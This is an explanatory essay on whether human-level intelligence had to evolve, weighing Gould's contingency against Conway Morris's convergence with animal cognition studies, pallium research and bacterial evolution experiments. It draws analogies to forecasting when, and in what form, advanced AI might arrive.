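# Whether human-level intelligence was bound to evolve, and what the answer means for forecasting AI

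## The question of replaying the history of life

Humans are the only species on Earth with open-ended language, culture that builds up across generations and, eventually, science. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such abilities had to evolve once life began, or whether they depended on a series of accidents that would seldom happen twice. They usually imagine returning the Earth to an earlier state, letting evolution run again, and seeing whether the same outcome recurs. A replay is any such rerun, imagined or real. Human-level intelligence means cognition that supports language, cumulative culture and, eventually, technology. It is narrower than complex cognition, which means the flexible learning, memory, problem solving and tool use found in apes, crows and octopuses.

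Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when the trait helps its bearers leave offspring. Genetic drift makes a gene variant more or less common through chance differences in which individuals reproduce. Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Contingency is an outcome's dependence on chance or on earlier events that could have gone differently.

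### Gould and Conway Morris

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), called the experiment "replaying life's tape". His evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a deposit in British Columbia that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from roughly half a billion years ago. He counted more than twenty basic designs of arthropod (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs), only four of which left lasting descendants. He also counted perhaps fifteen or more animals that fit no living group. He found no sign that the survivors were better built than the animals that died out, and suspected that survival had been close to a lottery. The survivors included *Pikaia*, then the earliest known chordate (the group that includes vertebrates). If its line had died out, there might be no vertebrates, and so no people.

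Gould calculated that if ten designs out of a hundred survive, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. The figure is correct but proves less than it seems to, because in a fair lottery any one design still survives in one replay out of ten. If three of the hundred designs could each have led to a thinking animal, at least one of them survives in about 27% of replays. Intelligence becomes very improbable only if history included many such draws in a row, and Gould believed that it did, mainly because of mass extinctions. He argued that a species usually survives a mass extinction because of a trait it evolved for a different purpose. Diatoms, single-celled members of the ocean plankton, can shut down as resting spores when seasonal nutrients run out. That ability may have helped them survive the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, though it would not have marked them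 as likely survivors beforehand.

Simon Conway Morris, the English palaeontologist on whose Burgess work Gould had leaned, reached the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). His main reason is convergence. Only some body designs work, he argues, and selection keeps pushing organisms towards those few, so different lineages reach them again and again. Wheels are a good way to move loads, yet animals do not roll about on them, because wheels need hard, flat ground and nature mostly offers mud. Sabre-toothed hunters, on the other hand, evolved among the placental cats of North America and again among the marsupials of South America. In a lecture abstract posted in 2024 he extends the point to molecules: carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with water, has evolved at least five times. He is blunt about where this leads. "Something very like a human is an evolutionary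 inevitability," wrote Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*. Had the apes failed to grow large brains, he thinks, dolphins or crows might have filled the place that humans now occupy, as Zach Zorich reports in Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?*

The absence of wheels shows that some designs fail, which narrows what is possible, but it does not show that a niche for a language-using, tool-making animal existed before any animal filled it. A review of *Life's Solution* in *Palaeontologia Electronica* raises this problem by citing the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who argued that organisms create their niches as much as they discover them. If he is right, the number of times lineages have entered other niches is weak evidence about ours.

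Gould and Conway Morris disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Both accepted that evolution involves convergence and accidents. They even swapped sides on the origin of life. Gould suspected it was virtually inevitable given the chemistry of the early oceans and atmosphere, while Conway Morris thinks it was highly improbable. Conway Morris should therefore expect a replay that starts from a lifeless Earth to produce no life.

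### Where to rewind, what may vary, what counts as the same

The question "would intelligence evolve again?" has no answer until the person asking it specifies how far back the replay begins, what may differ from the original run, and how closely the outcome must match the original to count.

The numbers below are invented only to show how the arithmetic works for the rewind point, the moment from which history is replayed. They are based on the assumption that every route to human-level intelligence passes through the same five stages. Complex cells are cells with a nucleus and internal compartments, like those of animals and plants.

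| Replay begins just before | Invented chance of this stage, given the earlier ones | Chance of reaching human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 20% | 0.07% |
| Complex cells | 1% | 0.36% |
| Animals with nervous systems | 50% | 36% |
| Complex cognition | 90% | 72% |
| Human-level intelligence | 80% | 80% |

Each figure in the last column is the chance of that row's stage multiplied by the chances of all later stages. The result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 starting just before complex cognition, and 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0036, or about one replay in 280, starting just before complex cells. Biologists who agree about every number in the table may therefore call human-level intelligence likely if they start with animals already in place, or very unlikely if they start with bacteria.

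The rewind point also limits what convergence can prove. Two lineages that independently evolve the same trait also share everything they inherited from their last common ancestor, the most recent organism from which both descend. Two mammal lineages that converge, for example, both began with a backbone, a brain and four limbs. Their convergence is evidence about replays that start from such an animal, but poor evidence about replays that start from a bacterium. Conway Morris recognizes this problem and tries to extend his argument to the earliest transitions. He notes, for instance, that sponges already have many of the proteins that nerve cells use in other animals. But he concedes that nobody can yet give a definitive answer for the major divisions of life, because the origins of most of them remain obscure.

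Multiplying the probabilities of stages in this way can mislead if the stages are not necessary. Suppose instead that a thousand independent routes led to intelligence, each with a chance of one in a thousand. At least one would succeed in about 63% of replays. Gould's remark that any pathway runs through thousands of improbable stages is a strong argument against the same path recurring, but a much weaker argument against intelligence evolving again if many paths lead to it. The two sides disagree in large part about how many paths do.

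Gould is inconsistent about what may vary in the rerun. At one point he asks for an identical starting point, and at another he invites the reader to alter some early event very slightly. The philosopher John Beatty analyses this inconsistency in *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*. The difference matters because, if the laws of nature are deterministic, an identical start gives an identical replay, and human intelligence always returns. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers sets out this old objection in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, along with three ways round it. One can hold that the universe contains real chance, change the starting point by too little for any human observer to notice, or ask how plausible human-like intelligence would seem to an observer who had seen only the beginning.

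Beatty has good reason to prefer replays that combine an identical start with real chance. Removing *Pikaia* by hand would show an experimenter what depended on it, but not how easily it might have died out on its own, which is what Gould wanted to know. For forecasting, though, the version with unnoticeably different starts is probably more useful, since no forecaster knows the exact state of the world. The probability of an outcome is then the share of replays, from starts that nobody could tell apart, in which it occurs. One still has to decide what chance covers. An asteroid already on course at the rewind point hits in every run if chance covers only mutations, births and deaths, but if it also covers impacts and climate, the dinosaurs may well survive longer than they did.

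Whether a replay would produce the same outcome also depends on how broadly the outcome is defined. *Homo sapiens* is one possible outcome, any species that builds technology is a broader one, and any animal with complex cognition is broader still. A replay without *Homo sapiens* may still produce a species that meets both broader definitions. Gould's own example of carnivorous birds shows why the definition matters. After the dinosaurs died out, giant flightless birds competed with mammals for the role of large land predator. The mammals won in North America and Europe, but in South America a separate group of giant birds did at least as well as the local mammals. Gould takes this as a replay with a different result, which is right if the outcome is "a mammal on top", but the result was the same both times if the outcome is "a large predator on land".

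Gould knew that the level of description mattered. He says physical law might lead us to expect animals with two matching sides and repeated parts, but not arthropods or vertebrates in particular. He puts *Homo sapiens* among the accidents. About self-conscious intelligence in any form, he writes "I simply do not know", and adds that it has never come close to evolving a second time on this planet. This position is more careful than the one usually attributed to him, and than his own claim elsewhere in the book that the chance of anything like human intelligence returning is "vanishingly small". Conway Morris predicts something *like* a human but doesn't say how similar it would be. In *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, the geneticist Virginie Orgogozo (2015) is right to ask what "same" means before anyone counts repetitions.

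### Two senses of contingency

In an earlier paper, *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty showed that Gould used "contingency" for two different ideas. The first is unpredictability, meaning that evolution can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point. The second is causal dependence, meaning that a different starting point would lead to a different outcome.

Genetic drift shows that evolution can be unpredictable without depending lastingly on the past. Beatty shows a computer simulation in which a gene variant, in a population of 100 with no selection, drifts from a single starting frequency to two quite different ones. The starting frequency still affects the odds here, because a variant that begins common is more likely to take over. But if mutation keeps turning each variant back into the other, the starting frequency stops mattering over a long enough time, while the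 result of any given run still depends on chance.

For dependence without chance, imagine two bowls side by side. A marble that someone releases inside the left-hand bowl always comes to rest at the bottom of the left-hand bowl, and the same goes for the right. Once the start is known nothing is uncertain, but the start decides everything. Beatty's biological case is the whale. Whales and fish both lack legs, for similar reasons, yet whales carry small useless pelvic bones because their ancestors walked, and selection has not wiped them away. The explanation needs no luck, only a different ancestor. (A marble in a single bowl is contingent in neither sense, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.)

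The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each sense. Biologists can test unpredictability by running evolution several times from the same starting point, as laboratories do when they found separate populations from cloned bacteria. Testing causal dependence requires different starting points under similar conditions, which is what convergence between lineages provides. Conway Morris's catalogue of convergences therefore counts mainly against causal dependence. Someone could accept every item in it and still think that *Pikaia* survived by luck. Beatty also describes a combined sense, common among historians, in which earlier states are necessary for an outcome but not sufficient. Human origins are contingent in this sense in Gould's account, because humans could not have evolved without *Pikaia* but its survival did not guarantee that they would.

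### Possible, probable, inevitable, predictable

Writers on this subject often use "possible", "probable" and "inevitable" interchangeably. An outcome is possible if it occurs in at least one replay, probable if it occurs in most, and inevitable if it occurs in practically all. The actual history of life proves only that human-level intelligence is possible. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that humans may be the probable outcome of life and the planet changing together, which is a weaker claim than Conway Morris makes.

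A claim that an outcome was inevitable is also incomplete without a time limit. Zorich reports Conway Morris's reply that the accidents seen in laboratory evolution are a question of time scales, and that selection will produce the outcome eventually. He may be right, but an event that is certain to happen given unlimited time can still be unlikely within a billion years. If it has a 1% chance in every hundred million years, its chance of happening in that period is less than 10%.

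An outcome can be close to inevitable without being predictable, because predictability depends on what an observer could know beforehand. Gould gives the example of two groups of marine worm, the polychaetes and the priapulids. In the Burgess Shale they have about the same number of genera, and the priapulids are more abundant. Today there are about 8,000 species of polychaete and about fifteen of priapulid. An observer at the time could not have predicted which group would do better, but that does not mean a replay would favour the priapulids. Polychaetes later evolved jaws, and if they were always likely to do so, their success may have been close to inevitable even though nobody could have predicted it. Conversely, an overall result can be predictable even when the individual events behind it are not inevitable. A casino can predict its yearly takings although no single spin of the roulette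 wheel had to come out as it did.

Biologists often mean something more modest by "predictable". Orgogozo points out that their predictions tend to rest on observed repetition, with little understanding of its causes, and usually start from some knowledge of the final environment. They can reasonably infer that a fast-swimming ocean animal will have a streamlined body, but they cannot use that inference to predict from a planet of microbes whether fast swimmers will ever exist. Recent research has largely adopted this narrower aim. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fishes in extreme environments, starts from the premise that both chance and repetition occur and examines when biologists can predict repetition.

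### The same question about artificial intelligence

There is a similar disagreement about AI. Some people think advanced AI is a predictable result of physics, economics and the growing scale of computation, so almost any industrial civilisation would develop it. Others think it depends on accidents and choices, such as who had which idea, what governments funded and which lines of research people dropped. Here too one must choose a point to rewind to (before or after the electronic computer, for example), decide whether wars and funding may vary along with individual careers, and specify whether the outcome is a particular kind of program or any machine that can do the work of a human scientist.

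A forecaster of evolution or AI may want to predict four things: arrival, date, order and form. Arrival is whether something appears within a stated period, and date is when it appears. Order is the sequence in which things appear. For example, complex cells came before animals, and machines might master mathematics before housework. Form is what the thing is like once it exists. An intelligent animal could be a primate or a dolphin, and an AI could be a neural network trained on text or a design that nobody has tried.

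Whether human-level intelligence arrives, when it arrives and what form it takes are connected questions, but being right about one doesn't guarantee being right about the others. Gould imagines a replay in which the complex cell takes twelve billion years to appear instead of two. The sun will have destroyed the Earth long before then, so a mistake about the date becomes a mistake about arrival. Form can vary even if arrival is inevitable. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* discusses the writer Kevin Kelly's conjecture that work on AI will produce "artificial aliens", minds that share some traits with ours but have others far outside anything evolution has produced. His conjecture may be wrong, but it is consistent with the view that advanced AI was always coming. Form is also where one would look for path dependence, in which early events have lasting effects, so similar starts can lead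 to different end states. Economists debate path dependence in markets, where an early lead may keep one design in use after a better one has appeared.

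## Complex cognition in other animals

When one lineage splits into two, evolution runs something close to a replay, because each branch then has its own mutations, accidents and surroundings. If both branches later acquire a trait that their last common ancestor lacked, the trait has evolved twice from the same starting point. An older split replays more of the route to intelligence, because the two branches shared less of it. The human and octopus lineages split before either had much of a brain, while humans and chimpanzees split long after apes had evolved large brains.

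The evolution of human intelligence can't by itself show how easily intelligence evolves, because of an observation selection effect, the bias that results when evidence can be collected only where observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that every species able to ask about its origins will find that intelligence evolved at least once, among its own ancestors, however rarely that happens. But it won't necessarily find complex cognition in animals outside its line of descent.

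Suppose one theory gives any animal lineage a one in two chance of evolving complex cognition, and a rival theory gives it one in a thousand. On both theories, the people comparing them will find complex cognition in their own lineage. But another lineage, picked in advance, is 500 times as likely to have it if the first theory is true. Complex cognition in octopuses is therefore better evidence about which theory is right than complex cognition in humans. This evidence doesn't extend to human-level intelligence, which no other living animal has.

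### Five comparisons with humans

The dates below come mostly from Shulman and Bostrom and from the planetary scientist Charles Lineweaver, who argues in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. Estimates of when humans and birds last shared an ancestor range from about 300 million years ago (Shulman and Bostrom) to about 320 million (Zaremba 2025, *Development and Evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes*).

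| Animals | When their last common ancestor with humans lived | Its probable nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Very simple, in a tiny worm-like animal |
| Crows and parrots | 300 to 320 million years ago | A small brain with the main forebrain regions already in place |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | A small mammalian brain |
| Dolphins | About 85 million years ago | A small mammalian brain |
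| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | A large brain, probably close to a living ape's in size |

In the best-known experiment on crows, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik (2002) gave two captive New Caledonian crows a straight wire and a hooked one, with a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube. When one bird unexpectedly took the hook away, the other, Betty, bent the straight wire and pulled up the bucket. She did it again in nine of ten later trials with only straight wire. Shulman and Bostrom note that she had no prior training. But Christian Rutz and colleagues (2016) reported that wild crows of this species bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have applied an existing habit to a new material. Researchers still disagree about how well she understood what a hook does.

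Most parrots don't depend on tools in the wild, so when one makes and uses a tool, the behaviour is harder to explain as an inherited routine. Alice Auersperg and colleagues (2012) described a captive Goffin's cockatoo, Figaro, that bit long splinters off a wooden beam and used them to rake in nuts from behind wire mesh. This evidence is limited because it comes from only one bird.

Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal visually and use tools. Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto (1992) trained some octopuses to attack a red ball and others a white one, then let untrained octopuses watch them from a neighbouring tank. When offered both balls without any reward, most of the watchers attacked the same colour as the octopus they had watched. Researchers still dispute whether this counts as learning from another's choice, since the watchers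 may simply have become interested in a ball they had seen in use. Social learning is also unexpected in an animal that lives mostly alone.

Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss (2006) tested whether three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo could recognize themselves in a very large mirror. They painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and put an invisible mark on the other side as a control. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the visible cross with her trunk while facing the mirror. The other two did not, but their failure is hard to interpret because elephants cover themselves with mud and dust and may not care about a mark. Passing the test may also show less about self-awareness than its supporters believe.

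Louis Herman, Douglas Richards and James Wolz (1984) taught a dolphin called Akeakamai a code of gestures in which order changed the meaning. The same gestures meant "take the hoop to the pipe" in one order and "take the pipe to the hoop" in the reverse order. She carried out many instructions she had never seen before. Ronald Schusterman and Robert Gisiner (1988) got similar results with sea lions and argued that the animals had learned the role of each position in the sequence, which falls well short of grammar.

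Dolphins also have the clearest fossil record of a separate rise in brain size. Palaeontologists measure it with the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. An average mammal has an EQ of about 1. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) gives an EQ of about 0.47 for the last common ancestor of whales and hippos, about 1.4 for the ancestor of all living whales and dolphins, and 4 to 5 for living dolphins, which is higher than for any primate except humans. Dolphin and primate brains share a basic mammalian plan, but their cell structure differs fundamentally.

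Chimpanzees and humans inherited most of what they share from a common ancestor, so ape cognition is poor evidence of convergence. It is much better evidence about the last steps in the evolution of human intelligence. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on physical problems, such as tracking hidden food or judging quantities. The children did far better at social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution. Critics object that human testers gave the children an advantage, because only the children were dealing with their own species. If the result holds, the children's lead was largely in learning from others, which cumulative culture depends on.

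Monkeys provide better cases of convergence among primates. The monkeys of the Americas separated from the lineage of Old World monkeys and apes more than 36 million years ago, when both lineages had relatively small brains. Mussini reports that capuchins and spider monkeys later reached relative brain sizes in the range of apes, and that capuchins have their own traditions of tool use. He thinks high general intelligence almost certainly arose at least three times within the Old World group, in baboons, macaques and apes.

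### The bird and mammal pallium

Species may behave alike because they inherited similar brains from a common ancestor. Birds and mammals are a good test of this because their forebrains look so different. In both, higher processing takes place largely in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, much of the pallium forms the neocortex, a sheet with six layers. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, and for that reason researchers once thought them incapable of the finer mental skills of mammals, according to *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*. Researchers later came to think that birds do similar work with a different layout, but disagreed about whether both groups inherited the same circuits and rearranged them or evolved their own separately.

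Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this by comparing cells. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of chicks, geckos and mice. (Amniotes include mammals, birds and reptiles.) They recorded when and where the neurons of each sensory circuit formed, and which genes were active in them. A circuit inherited from a common ancestor should usually grow from the same part of the embryo, in much the same order. In these animals the corresponding neurons formed at different times and in different regions, although the adult circuits do similar jobs. The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved the circuits independently, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*.

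Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. The animals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp the activity of other neurons. Excitatory neurons, which pass activity on, have changed much more, except in and around the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Even so, neurons in one bird region, the mesopallium, resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Two regions at the top and bottom of the bird pallium also come to use similar sets of genes late in development. This matters for the whole method of comparing cell types, because it means that cells can become alike without a common origin, even within one brain.

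In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker and colleagues studied enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which cells switch a gene on. They trained neural networks to recognise the enhancer patterns of each cell type, then measured how well the patterns matched between species. Inhibitory neurons and supporting cells matched closely. Excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees, and those in the bird mesopallium were again closest to those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

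The common ancestor of birds and mammals therefore supplied a pallium, a stock of inhibitory neurons and perhaps the overall layout. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* compares turtles with geckos, and its results suggest that this ancestor already had all the main divisions of the pallium, which each lineage then altered in its own way. Birds and mammals seem to have separately evolved the wiring for advanced sensory processing, along with many of the excitatory cells in it.

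Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) goes somewhat further than these results support. The teams studied chickens, geckos and mice, none of which is noted for complex cognition, and the circuits they traced are common to birds or mammals in general. Crows and parrots became unusually clever much later, through changes the three papers don't cover. Still, the papers make it unlikely that crows and apes simply have enlarged versions of the same inherited circuits.

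### The case against convergence on human-level intelligence

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the classic statement of the opposing case in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964). He accepted that the universe probably contains many planets with life, but he rejected Earth's history as a guide to what happens on them, because each species results from one long chain of ancestors and environments. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist," he wrote (quoted on daviddarling.info). Lineweaver adds that no extinct species has ever evolved again. These points are good evidence that *Homo sapiens* would not evolve again if Earth's history were replayed, but they leave open whether some other species would develop technology.

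In a 1995 exchange with the biologist Ernst Mayr, the astronomer Carl Sagan considered the chances that any creature, not just humans, would evolve the ability to build and operate a radio telescope. He argued that even if each evolutionary route to such a creature was unlikely, there could be enough routes to make the overall chance substantial. He also thought that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that bacteria, single-celled organisms with complex cells, fungi and plants never became intelligent. Among more than 28 major groups of animals, only the chordates, which include the vertebrates, did so, with octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second. Within the chordates, only one small branch of the primates reached high intelligence.

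Mayr's count combines two different starting points for replaying evolution. That bacteria went three billion years without evolving brains is almost no evidence about replays that start with animals that already have nervous systems. His conclusion about vertebrates also depends on which outcome he is counting. Only humans have reached human-level intelligence, but crows, parrots, elephants and dolphins also have complex cognition, so it is wrong to claim that primates are alone in having it.

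Lineweaver mainly disputes the fossil evidence for a general trend towards larger brains. Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960, had told him that brains grew steadily throughout evolution. Lineweaver replies that plotting nose length along the ancestry of living elephants would also show a long, steady rise, though noses in general have shown no such tendency. Humans picked brain size because they are extreme in it, so a rise along the human line was guaranteed. He also complains that the standard graph gives the human species one line, the same as it gives groups containing thousands of species, most of which kept roughly the same relative brain size for 200 million years.

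Lineweaver is right about the human line. But the graph also shows relative brain size rising in birds, in dolphins, and in hoofed mammals and carnivores after they split from our ancestors, and his comparison with the elephant's trunk can't explain those increases. He removes the three groups from a second version of the graph, which leaves growth only on the line leading to humans. To justify leaving them out, he needs a separate argument, that their shared ancestry made the increases not fully independent.

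Long-isolated continents offer a test that doesn't rely on brain size. The supercontinent Pangaea began to break up about 180 million years ago, and land animals on the pieces then evolved separately for tens of millions of years. If evolution tends to fill a niche for a technological species, such species should have appeared on several of the pieces. BBVA OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022) gives Lineweaver's favourite example, Australia. After 55 to 100 million years of isolation, it had produced kangaroos, platypuses and half-tonne flightless birds but nothing like a human, or even a primate. In *Paleontological Tests* he concludes more generally that independent continents should have produced many technological species, but produced none.

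The starting dates of these trials appear sound. *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space*, an article by two astronomers in The Conversation, compares the dates when continents separated with the dates when animal groups separated. Geologists read the first from magnetic minerals in rock, and biologists estimate the second from differences in DNA. The two sets of dates agreed after the astronomers excluded species that could easily cross oceans. The article describes this as preparation for measuring how fast animals on different continents had moved towards an "intelligence niche", but does not report such a rate.

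The continents test provides real evidence against the view that technological species evolve quickly, but only weak evidence against the view that they evolve eventually. Suppose that a technological species has a constant chance of appearing on any isolated continent with mammals and birds, with an average wait of 100 million years. Australia would still have gone without one in 37% to 58% of replays, depending on how long it was isolated. Four such continents, each isolated for 75 million years, would all go without one in only about 5% of replays, so that result would count heavily against so short a wait. If the average wait were a billion years, all four would go without one in about 74% of replays, but over a full billion years a technological species would almost certainly appear on at least one of them.

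Madagascar was also a poorer trial than Australia. BBVA OpenMind notes that its smaller size limited its variety of animals and kept large plant-eaters and predators from evolving there. The chance of success probably rose with time, too. Mussini finds that the traits he considers necessary for cumulative culture (high general intelligence, social living, tool use and socially transmitted behaviour) came together no earlier than 102 million years ago, and among vertebrates mainly after about 34 million years ago. If he is right, much of Australia's isolation passed before success was likely anywhere.

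Lineweaver also objects to the category itself. Sagan defines the "functional equivalent of humans" so strictly that only humans qualify on Earth, yet he expects to find others on other planets. Lineweaver thinks a single member doesn't make a group. But every trait that evolved repeatedly began with a single case. Insects were the only flying animals for about a hundred million years before pterosaurs evolved flight, and an observer in that period could have used the same argument to dismiss flight as a peculiarity of insects.

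### Conway Morris's and Powell's replies

Conway Morris devotes a chapter of *Life's Solution*, *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (2003), to Simpson's challenge. He again relies on convergence, and one of his examples is ants, which evolved farming and organised warfare independently of humans. But ants farm without anything like human thought, so the example shows convergence in the outcome rather than in the kind of mind behind it, and gives his argument less support than it needs.

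Conway Morris also assumes that evolution will eventually fill any niche that exists. The biologist Jerry Coyne, on his blog Why Evolution Is True, calls this "complete twaddle" and points out that snakes have existed for about 125 million years and none has evolved to live on grass. One of his readers suggested that digesting grass takes a bulky gut, which a long thin body can't easily hold. If so, the niche was never open to snakes. A defender of Conway Morris can say the same about any niche that stays empty, but then the claim can't be tested.

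In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that brains that combine information from the senses into a usable picture of the surroundings evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. He thinks this makes minds of some kind a fairly repeatable outcome, but he does not extend the claim to human-level intelligence. Cumulative culture has evolved only once, and Powell thinks it unlikely to recur even where life evolves "complex brains, sociality, and intelligence broadly conceived" (quoted in Mussini). The biologist Anna Dornhaus similarly holds that problem solving, learning and tool use are common among Earth's organisms, while human-like intelligence is unique.

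Mussini disagrees with Powell about the last step. He argues that as life diversified, more and more lineages acquired the traits that cumulative culture depends on, so the chance of another technological species has been rising and humans are unlikely to be the last. Mills and colleagues question how large the step is, because researchers keep finding supposedly human abilities, such as tool use, in other animals. Both arguments make the step look smaller, but neither provides a second example of an animal taking it. Powell's division fits the present evidence best, since even a small difference in behaviour could be hard to evolve.

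### How far the animal evidence reaches

Shared ancestry weakens every case in the table to some degree. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them detect light with proteins called opsins, and their development depends on some of the same regulatory genes, including PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Lineweaver calculates that animals with separately evolved eyes diverged about 500 million years ago, so they have been apart for roughly 12% of life's 4-billion-year history. He describes them as "working in the same workshop, with the same tools". He thinks the same is true of brains, and that dolphins and humans both evolved large ones because they had inherited the same limited set of features that evolution could easily adjust.

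The percentage of evolutionary history that two lineages share is a poor measure of what they inherited for a particular trait. Octopuses and humans share about 85% of life's history, yet almost all of the evolution of both brains took place in the remaining 15%. A better test is whether their common ancestor had the parts that made the later brains possible. It did have neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that it may also have had some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism that arose by extraordinary luck and without which neither brain could have evolved. Powell and Carlos Mariscal (2015) rightly conclude in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that repetition that depends on inherited machinery does not refute Gould, and the animal evidence is about replays that start with simple nervous systems.

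Lineweaver's objection that shared genes make two successes less than independent also applies to the failures he cites on separate continents. Mammals in Australia and South America descended from common ancestors, so a single inherited limitation could have held both groups back.

The next difficulty is that people noticed clever animals first and counted them as trials afterwards. Under the rival theory from earlier, each lineage has a one in a thousand chance of evolving complex cognition. Among a thousand lineages, at least one would probably succeed, so a single clever octopus would be weak evidence against the theory. The chance of four or more successes would be only about 2%, but among ten thousand lineages, four would be fewer than expected. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many lineages count as separate trials, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

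In a comment on Coyne's post, Richard Dawkins proposes systematically counting how often each kind of trait has evolved. By his rough tally, eyes evolved several dozen times, stings about a dozen, flight and echolocation four times each, and language with recursive grammar once. Complex cognition is harder to count because it has no sharp boundary. The encephalisation quotient (EQ) can be used to compare vertebrates but doesn't apply to octopuses, and behavioural tests tend to favour animals that can handle objects. Mussini's comparison of fossil and living monkeys comes closer to what Dawkins wants because it applies one measure across whole groups and includes the branches where little changed.

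Even a fair count would not settle whether these brains could evolve to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom caution that an animal's intelligent behavior may come from a design that is hard to extend that far. They compare it to a chess program that beats every human at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If crow or octopus brains are like that, how easily they evolved is weak evidence about how hard it was for ours to evolve. Selection effects add to the problem, because any observer's ancestors must have had a design that could be extended, however unusual such designs are.

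The evidence from birds is mildly encouraging. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that large parrots and crows have at least as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much bigger brains. Their neurons are densely packed, and flight may limit the size of their brains more than any flaw in the design does. But bird brains are wired differently from those of mammals. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* shows that some bird neurons send more feedback to the cells that receive sensory input, and that those input cells connect directly to the striatum, which helps select movements. Nobody knows whether such differences would matter in a much larger bird brain.

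Octopuses look like a less promising starting point. Most of their neurons are in their arms, and their nerve fibres lack the fatty insulation that speeds signals in vertebrates. Most species live only a year or two and die around the time their eggs hatch, so parents have no chance to teach their young. Dolphins live long and learn from one another but have no hands, and Lineweaver observes that they have had large brains for some 20 million years without getting any closer to building a radio telescope. These obstacles to technology are specific to particular animals, and some have little to do with how well a brain design scales.

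Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the animal evidence counts against any extremely difficult step between the first simple nervous systems and brains like those of crows, elephants and dolphins. The evidence doesn't rule out a difficult step between those brains and ours. The absence of a second technological species can't prove that there was such a step, because the first technological species may prevent others from evolving.

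## Replays in laboratories and computers

Gould thought nobody could carry out his experiment. Biologists now run small versions of it, mostly with microbes, which reproduce within hours and survive freezing. These experiments avoid a problem with the animal evidence, where people noticed the clever species first and had no agreed way to count the lineages that failed. An experimenter sets up every population in advance, so the record includes the failures too.

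*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) divides the experiments into three designs. A parallel replay starts several populations from one ancestor and keeps them in identical conditions, so any differences between them must come from chance. An analytic replay restarts evolution from samples frozen at different times in one population's history to find when an outcome became more or less likely. A historical difference experiment puts populations with different pasts into the same new environment to see whether they become alike. The parallel design tests unpredictability, the first of Beatty's two senses of contingency, and the other two test causal dependence.

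### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-known replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski of Michigan State University founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in six or seven generations. Every 500 generations it freezes a sample of each population that researchers can revive later. The populations never mix and the strain does not swap genes, so mutation supplies all the new variation.

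By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations, and in many ways they had evolved alike. All twelve grew faster than their ancestor, had larger cells and were much fitter, which the laboratory measures by making them compete with it. Mutations had built up in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same point in the DNA. All twelve had also lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that the liquid doesn't contain.

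The populations also differed. Half evolved much higher mutation rates. One population split before generation 6,000 into two types that still live side by side. The first grows faster on glucose, and the second survives better once the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on the remains of dead cells. The largest difference involved citrate.

### The population that learned to use citrate

The liquid contains glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. Citrate keeps iron dissolved so that the bacteria can absorb it, but they need far less than they get. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, traces the surplus to a recipe that a bacteriologist devised in the 1940s for experiments with penicillin, and that later laboratories kept. *E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it switches on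 the gene for the transporter that would bring citrate into the cell only when there is no oxygen. For fifteen years, none of the bacteria in the flasks could use this large supply of food.

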